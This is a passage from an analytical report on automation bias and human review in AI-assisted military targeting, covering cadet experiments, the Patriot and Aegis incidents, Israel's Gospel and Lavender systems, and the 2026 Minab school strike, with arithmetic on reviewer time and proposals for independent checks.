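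The figures on wrong and right AI advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
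| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong AI advice. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the 95 percent confidence intervals were 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is probably real.

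Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were as averse as the public and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The numbers don't really support these conclusions. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the 45 percent of all rounds in that row is about nine in ten of the rounds in which the AI was right. Most of these participants had presumably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

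A rough adjustment suggests instead that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. If the cadets were as accurate at first as they had been in practice, about 60 of them were wrong when the AI was right, and about half of those refused its advice. On the same assumption, members of the public who were wrong when the AI was right refused its advice about four times in five. This is only an estimate, because people may have done better or worse in the timed rounds than in practice.

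Cadets changed their answers almost equally often after advice from the AI and from the human analyst, and the small difference among the public could have been chance. By the stricter definition, the experiment gives little sign of aversion to algorithms as such, and some of the "automation bias" may be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in real life, if the description were true. In the experiment, the cadets believed the label even though the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

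It is harder to say why the cadets did better. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI, but background in AI had no clear effect on who followed wrong advice. The earlier study would not have predicted the cadets' behaviour either. By its published coefficients, people are most willing to change an answer at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41, although the two studies calculated the score slightly differently. The cadets may instead have taken the task more seriously, or three more years of news about AI errors may have made everyone more careful.

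The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and saw more benefits in it, but they also had doubts about its accuracy that could have protected them from trusting it too much. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more of the public agreed than disagreed.

The experiment's main limitation as a guide to command posts is that the advice was wrong half the time, so anyone who mostly ignored it did well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who resists an unreliable aid for 12 minutes might still stop checking one that has been right all month. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, and no lives depended on the answers.

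### Higher stakes and senior officers

People may trust software less when a mistake would kill civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes an experiment with a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

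Some of that reluctance may have been good judgement, because people should be more certain before acting when a wrong strike would do more harm. Reluctance is aversion to the algorithm only if the person would have accepted an equally reliable recommendation from a human analyst.

Senior officers' trust also appears to be conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 with a conjoint experiment. In this method, people respond to descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out which features change their answers. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical features, the type of operation and the oversight. The survey measured attitudes to imaginary systems, and the same officers could behave differently with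 a real recommendation and a deadline.

In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko notes that users who distrust a new system can slow down the approval of targets, which is one of the problems the system was supposed to solve.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defence system is the best-known military case of too much trust. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the operators believed their battery was under attack. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their overlapping pulses had created a false ballistic missile track.

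Between those two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) points out in *Machine Failing* that the three cases made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot batteries were in. Breaking Defense (2017) reports that they were in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit, and would fire unless a person stopped them. In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. By either account, people could have prevented the shooting. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that they had about one minute to decide.

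The Army had prepared its crews to trust the machine. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because crews have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to the crews' trust, though its record in that war was not as good as it seemed. A timing error in the software had caused a Patriot battery to fail to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran.

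John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The loss of the F/A-18 supports this. According to Breaking Defense, it happened after the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. Patriot's trouble telling friends from enemies had already appeared in training exercises, and coalition pilots were afraid to fly near it. A Pentagon review board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the fault. The contractor had put off getting most feedback from soldiers until the design was nearly complete and changes were expensive.

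The two explanations lead to different remedies. Automation bias can occur only when other evidence is available, and a crew with a minute to decide about a false missile track may not have had much. But the crew knew, or could have known, that the sky over Iraq held many coalition aircraft and very few Iraqi missiles. With so low a base rate, most missile alarms were likely to be false. A well-trained crew might have asked for confirmation for that reason alone, but a crew that had practised only quick reactions was unlikely to think of it.

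### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot and has similar modes. In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show that two organisations with similar equipment can give people very different roles.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track |
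| Training | Fast, repeated drills | Warnings that equipment may be faulty |
| Responsibility | In practice, left largely to the system | Explicitly with the sailors on watch |
| Best-known error | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | An airliner shot down in 1988 |

The Navy's scepticism also has risks. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment used to query aircraft electronically may be malfunctioning, so a missing reply proves little. The manual recommends sending other aircraft to look, but says that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who knows the equipment is unreliable can therefore still fire at an airliner with a faulty transponder.

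The comparison shows that an organisation can encourage automation bias through its defaults and drills, whatever its individual soldiers think of AI. It can't establish which approach is safer, because Patriot crews face ballistic missiles more often, which makes automatic fire easier to justify, and because a few famous disasters are weak evidence of error rates.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and headed towards it. The crew reported a descending F-14 fighter, but the aircraft was a climbing airliner, and the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied the correct altitude. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and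 the decision to fire.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Official investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit the event they expect.

Kahn and colleagues' cadet study presents the case as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected the machine's correct output. Ding's reconstruction makes that interpretation doubtful. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so during a battle an operator had to remember or write down an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with older versions of the equipment, had argued fiercely for displaying the rate of change, but lost. Some crew members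 may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

A third possibility is that the crew read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes had given the airliner the track number 4474. Aegis may have automatically replaced this with a number from another ship and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. If so, anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got an accurate reading for the Navy aircraft, which was descending. The sailors' mistake would then have been to trust the computer's answer, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion.

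Nobody has settled which account is right, and more than one could be, but they lead to different remedies. More trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who had the wrong track number. An arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and an alert whenever the system changed a track number, would have helped with either kind of mistake without anyone having to trust the system more or less.

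### Explanations and confidence displays

Developers often propose that software should explain its recommendations, and *Black Box Warfare* provides some evidence for this from an experiment with a military task. Explanations reduced participants' algorithm aversion and led them to consider the recommendations more carefully. Explanations therefore seem to help people who trust too little.

Explanations are less helpful for people who trust a recommendation too much. The cadet study cites research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best against automation bias made people check the output against something else. For a suspected launcher, the explanation "missile tube visible on the left side" gives the analyst something to look for, while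 "consistent with known launcher activity" makes the label more persuasive without giving the analyst anything to check.

A confidence score is meant to help people judge when to be careful, but neither aircraft experiment tested one. Participants saw a general description of how well tested the adviser was, which was the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn found that the description mattered mainly to people who already had above-average trust in AI. A confidence display might therefore have the least effect on people with low trust in AI, who most need persuading. Confidence scores that were higher for right answers than for wrong ones did help people in civilian experiments, and a military display would have to meet that condition too.

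Maathuis and Cools include both remedies in their simulated planning team. But they assumed both a score of 0.75 for the quality of the AI's explanations and a rule for how trust responds, so the simulation is no evidence that either remedy works.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Officers who record their own opinion first cannot have taken it from the software. Participants in both aircraft experiments and clinicians in the seven medical studies did this. But no one in the aircraft experiments saw the advice first, so the results don't show whether committing to an answer first reduces errors. Researchers could test this easily and cheaply by showing half of the participants the advice first.

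People who answer before seeing a recommendation will probably become attached to their first answers. Cadets kept theirs after 86 percent of recommendations, and at least some were wrong to do so. On the USS Vincennes, the belief that an attack was coming may have affected how the crew read the aircraft's altitude. A first opinion protects against bad advice only if it is based on the evidence and the officer is still willing to change it.

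An analyst with a day to check a bridge can write down a view before seeing the system's recommendation, but a Patriot crew with one minute probably cannot. In air defence, it would make more sense to ask operators a narrower question before the classification appears, such as whether the track is climbing or whether a friendly flight is due on that route.

### Training on machine failures

People who have seen the software fail should be better at recognising the next failure, but ordinary exercises may not give them the chance to see one. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and an operator handles 50 recommendations in an exercise, the operator has a 60 percent chance of seeing no errors. As the software improves, instructors have to plant more failures.

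The evidence that training with faulty software helps in military tasks is indirect. The cadets did better than the public, but they had received a general education in technology and decision-making, and nobody randomly assigned some of them to such training. The Patriot case suggests that drills without failures are harmful, though the crews also had other problems.

Health care researchers have tested teams working with AI whose performance was strong, mediocre or poor. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that even experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

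Failures planted in drills have to be realistic and unexpected. If soldiers know that the third recommendation in every drill is wrong, they will learn to reject the third one. When the Navy tested Aegis, crews could work out what was coming and when, because threats always came from a predictable direction and other aircraft left the area just before a test began.

Too many failures can also teach people to ignore alarms. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with obscure error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When the machine malfunctioned dangerously, they pressed the key again, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A training programme therefore needs to measure how well soldiers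 accept right advice as well as how well they catch wrong advice.

People also need enough practice working without the machine to be able to take over from it. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover. According to the CSET study, pilots had less practice at flying in difficult conditions because of automation. A targeting analyst who has only accepted or rejected boxes on a screen could have the same problem when the software stops working.

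### The US Air Force's attempts to build trust

The US Air Force now wants its people to work with AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task without waiting for instructions. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with these agents. The service has also tested AI in operational planning trials.

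Much of the current effort goes into education and practice. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND report that proposes short certificates airmen could collect over their careers to build their AI skills. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports an argument by Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, that trust between operators and the new semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside piloted jets has to start with simulations and exercises.

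Simulation is more promising than certification because operators can see the machine fail without anyone getting hurt. But the trust it builds will be warranted only if the simulated machine fails as often as the real one, and in the same ways. Certification could even lead people to trust AI too much if it gives them only a modest background, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found people most willing to follow AI advice.

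Officers have also suggested limiting what they ask of the software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general responsible for the Air Force's command and battle-management programmes, said that operators can check the results of narrow uses because they still have a good idea of what those results should look like. This is a sound principle because it preserves the independent evidence a reviewer needs. It becomes harder to follow as agents take on longer tasks, since few people can say in advance what the right plan for a thousand sorties looks like.

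In *Trust But Verify*, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perry suggests judging language models on character, competence and control, much as people judge one another. Perry compares models on published tests of qualities such as truthfulness and robustness, and finds that none is perfect but some suit a given mission better than others. Such a comparison can help the Air Force choose a model, but an operator cannot use it to tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

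Defence companies tend to treat trust as something to increase. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes weapons against drones, said that operators need to trust their systems when a swarm leaves them only seconds. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt wants people to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. That may be reasonable for shooting down drones over an empty range, where a false alarm wastes only a little electricity. Over a city with airliners and friendly aircraft, the operator would face the same problem as the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft when they had only seconds to decide and good reasons to trust the machine.

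## What a reviewer can check: time and independent evidence

An operator with seconds to decide can do little except accept or reject the machine's output, while someone with minutes or hours can look for evidence that it is wrong. The quality of this check depends on how long the reviewer has for each target and whether they can learn anything the software did not use.

### How long a reviewer has

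If 20 reviewers each work for 12 hours without a break, they have 14,400 minutes between them. Spending equal time on each target, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and less than 3 minutes for 5,000.

The number of reviewers is invented, but the numbers of targets are realistic. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and Manson says Maven can process 5,000 targets a day with language models. The table also includes the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day. The last column assumes that a careful check takes 45 minutes. In that time, a reviewer might compare a recent picture with an older one, look the building up on public maps and ask somebody who knows the area.

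| Targets to review in 12 hours | Minutes for each target | Minutes per person if two people must review each | Reviewers needed for a 45-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 42 | 21 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 7 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 1.4 | 313 |

In these figures, every target is treated as new, but many are not. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former military leaders, that US Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that people look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For a bridge that analysts studied properly last year, 14 minutes may be plenty, because the reviewer only has to check whether anything has changed.

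Reviewers can also divide their time unequally. If they give each of the 1,000 targets a five-minute look, they have enough time left for a 45-minute check of about 200 of them. This works only if reviewers can tell from the short look which 200 need the longer check. With 5,000 targets, the short looks alone would take 25,000 minutes, far more than the team has.

Software that speeds up the rest of the work could give reviewers more time. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had helped compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The same testimony, Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), also reports that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. The two claims probably describe different steps, and neither shows how long anyone spent checking a target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official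 now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### Errors that more time does not reveal

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 are wrong. In 20 cases it has misread a picture, for example by labelling a timber lorry as a launcher. In the other 30, the building is no longer military, but the database entry and the stored picture both date from when it was. A reviewer who has only the entry and the picture will find more of the 20 misread pictures in an hour than in three minutes, but the 30 buildings will look like valid targets however long the reviewer studies them.

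A team with little time can prevent more wrong strikes than a team with plenty if it has other evidence to check. Suppose 20 wrong targets come from misread pictures and 30 from old records. A team that spends a whole day looking at the screen might catch 19 of the misread pictures and none of the old records, so 31 wrong strikes go ahead. A team that has 14 minutes for each target, and spends half of them on public maps and new pictures, might catch 12 of the misread pictures and 18 of the old records, so 20 wrong strikes go ahead.

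Repeating a review helps less when the reviewers rely on the same evidence. If one review has an 80 percent chance of catching a wrong database entry, the chance that five independent reviews all miss it is about 3 in 10,000. If all five rely on that same entry, the chance that they all miss the error could stay close to 20 percent, even though the file would show five approvals.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

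The shortest reported review times for a targeting aid come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and another called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for two articles in +972 Magazine, *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024).

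Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day. One of Abraham's sources said that staff worked too fast to examine a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. The army has described the goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. This is an odd goal for a check, because reviewers who copied the software would meet it.

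According to Abraham's six sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for people with similar features, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, since the militant groups' fighters were men.

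A team of 20 people spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in a little over ten hours. Checking for a male voice would catch an error only if the software had marked a woman. Reviewers using that check would approve most of the people Abraham's sources described as wrongly marked, who included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name.

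The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. The figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wider use of the list. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people the software marked would be mistakes, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate may not have held for the whole list, because officers changed the score needed to count as a militant, and a lower threshold includes more people with weak links or none. The check also relied on the army's own intelligence, so it could not reveal mistakes in that intelligence.

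Approval could also be out of date by the time of the strike. The army often hit people at home, and the sources said the bombing could come hours after an alert that a man had arrived. Sometimes he had left and only his family was there. Even a careful reviewer could not have prevented this without checking again before the strike.

The army rejects much of this account. It says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says the database does not provide a list of people approved for attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

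Both sides describe software that brings together data about people, followed by a human decision. They disagree about what the human did, which the army could measure. Its computers may well have recorded when an analyst opened each file, which evidence the analyst looked at and when the approval came. Until someone publishes such records, the claim of 20 seconds rests on anonymous testimony, and the claim of independent examination rests on the army's word. One of Abraham's sources defended the system by saying that a statistical method was more trustworthy than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grief is a good reason to want a second opinion, but an analyst could hardly form an independent judgment in 20 seconds.

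### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Classes had begun that morning, and when the war started, staff told parents to collect their children. A surviving teacher said she was in the schoolyard with preschool children when the first missile hit.

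Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It also records that the Minab prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child, to replace an earlier figure of 168. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) still used the higher figure of 175, which the Miami Herald (2026) attributes to Iranian officials. The totals of 156 and 157 are more reliable because investigators compiled them later and matched them to names.

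The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to The Washington Post (2026), which cited the New York Times.

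In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. His count includes only cases his command accepts and would omit a strike on the wrong building that hurt nobody, so it does not establish the very low error rate it suggests. In an exchange described by the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, he acknowledged that, at the time of his testimony, the Pentagon had not investigated reports of strikes on other schools and hospitals. The following week he said that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 reported incidents and that only Minab "correlated" with a US strike. Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* quotes him as adding that the site "is an active IRGC base" (the IRGC is the Revolutionary Guard).

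### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school and the base were part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to satellite pictures described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A picture from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The main US target database still listed the building as a military facility.

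An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its findings. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

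People reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated its database entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary (Kaine, 2026) that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews happened during years of peace, so the rush at the start of the war cannot explain why the entry stayed out of date. If each reviewer started from the database entry and the earlier approvals, they repeated the same check rather than adding an independent one.

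Old pictures explain only part of the mistake. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the military used imagery that was seven years old. But a picture from 2019 should already have shown the walls and the playground, if the dates in the other accounts are right. Perhaps the reviewers had a worse picture or barely looked at it. They may also have seen a naval facility because they had read that label. A new picture would have helped mainly if someone had looked at it without knowing the label.

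Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error, but it is optional under US doctrine, and it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs.

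There were also fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site. These details come from a summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, though Gillibrand's office also gives the 90 percent figure.

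In a 12-hour day, one person reviewing 1,000 targets could have given each 43 seconds, and ten people could have given each about 7 minutes. The question reviewers ask may matter more than the time they have, because someone checking whether a target is still valid starts from its military history, while a civilian-protection officer asks who uses the buildings on the block.

In the last days of February, after the order came, commanders had to finalise targets for a very large opening attack. Maven did in minutes what used to take staff hours. According to CNN's sources, as cited by The New Arab, analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

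A reviewer could have found this error quickly. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. At five minutes per target, seven people who read Persian could search for 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. They could have started months earlier, since the compound was a fixed target. Nobody could have known beforehand which search would matter, so somebody would have had to order a search for every target.

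### Whether AI contributed

Nearly everyone who has described the case agrees that a database entry was wrong, but they disagree about whether AI helped turn that entry into a strike.

Albergotti blames people, citing sources who say that the compound would have been on a list prepared in advance and that Maven's AI mostly serves to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more pictures and records than people can. That is true if somebody has set up the software to make the comparison, but software that takes the database entry as given will repeat any error in it faster than people would.

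Klare reports that officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Both happened before the US military used AI to select targets on the scale it did in Iran.

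AI plays a larger part in Bloomberg's account. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that it had identified a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If so, automation bias led them into an error of omission. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the article, which lists AI as one of three causes.

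Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The claim that people had chosen the target long before could still be true, because Maven can rank targets already in a database and may have recommended an entry that an analyst created more than ten years earlier. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision.

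Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may well be correct contractually. But if the staff expected the software to identify such deficiencies and Palantir thought that was someone else's job, nobody was checking for them.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence and that the greater concern is how such systems amplify existing failures. The Minab evidence fits this reasonably well. An old database entry causes harm only when someone acts on it, and a system that prepares 1,000 strikes in a day acts on far more entries than a staff working by hand.

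The evidence is much stronger for the database failure than for the reliance on AI. Satellite pictures, a note from 2019 and several independent reports all support the database failure. The claim about reliance on AI is based on unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and partly on what their colleagues expected of Maven. The reviews before the war also suggest that the school might have been hit even in a slower campaign run without AI. A slower campaign would have left more time to find the website, but the extra time would have helped only if someone had the task of looking for it.

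The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry. The investigators reportedly submitted it in April, according to Senator Chris Van Hollen's office. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months, while leaders delayed ordering the standard review of the underlying intelligence. That review is the part most likely to explain what happened to the analyst's note. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is compatible with every account of the strike. It would be more useful to know what the person who approved the target had on the screen, and for how long.

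### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person can approve a target in seconds, but the time needed to establish that the target is genuine depends on the evidence.

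The hearing was apparently the one held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein, representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa, who researches applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender in the record. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the hearing could raise the concern but not establish how long reviewers in Iran had spent on each target.

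In July, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill exempts missile defence. The check would give commanders the separate evidence that approval needs, and the exemption makes sense where crews have only seconds.

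However, the bill's test might not have saved the school, because the target database, MIDB, is a non-AI source. A commander could have met the requirement by checking that Maven's recommendation agreed with MIDB, even though Maven may have taken the target from the same entry. The bill would give better protection if it required a source that was not used to make the recommendation, whether or not that source used AI. An image model's analysis of a picture taken that morning would be a better check than a typed record from 2013.

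### Central Command's new checks

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also brought more public information into targeting and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) lists these changes in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These changes address the errors that the accounts describe, which is encouraging, but no one has published results from them.

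The new checks are independent only if they use different evidence. Even a much better AI model will usually reach the same conclusion from the same database entry. It might detect a contradiction within the entry, such as a military label beside a recent note about a playground. In Minab the note was in another tool, so simply connecting the two systems could have helped more than a better model with access to only one.

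Public information is more independent because Iranian parents, teachers and businesses created it for their own purposes. It could also save reviewing time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are now civilian buildings. Software that compares every target with public maps and websites flags 7 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 50 (5 percent) of the other 990. At 45 minutes each, checking the 57 flagged targets takes about 43 hours, which four people can do in a 12-hour shift. Checking all 1,000 would take 750 hours.

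The 943 targets without a flag would still include three civilian buildings. These may be small clinics with no website, or schools in villages that nobody has mapped. Reviewers have more reason than before to trust an unflagged target, because the civilian share has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. But if they stop checking unflagged targets, nobody will find the three. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data before it could, and they will rely on it more now that it can.

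An enemy can also plant false public information. If a map listing were enough to remove a target, the Revolutionary Guard could register its barracks as a school. A flag should therefore lead a person to look for something harder to fake, such as satellite pictures from several days that show children arriving in the morning. This check takes longer than 14 minutes, but it is possible for a fixed target that has been on the list for years.

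There are too few people in place to test whether all this works. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Maven also cannot correct the official target database. If it flags a school and a commander removes the school from today's list, the database will still label the site a "naval facility" until a person changes the entry, and another planner may find that entry next year. The analyst's discovery in 2019 had no effect for much the same reason.

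A simple safeguard would be to block a strike when the evidence about who uses a building is more than, say, 30 days old. This needs no AI, but it has to use the date of the evidence rather than the date of the last approval. The Minab file may have looked up to date because people kept approving it.

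## AI-proposed plans and advice in a crisis

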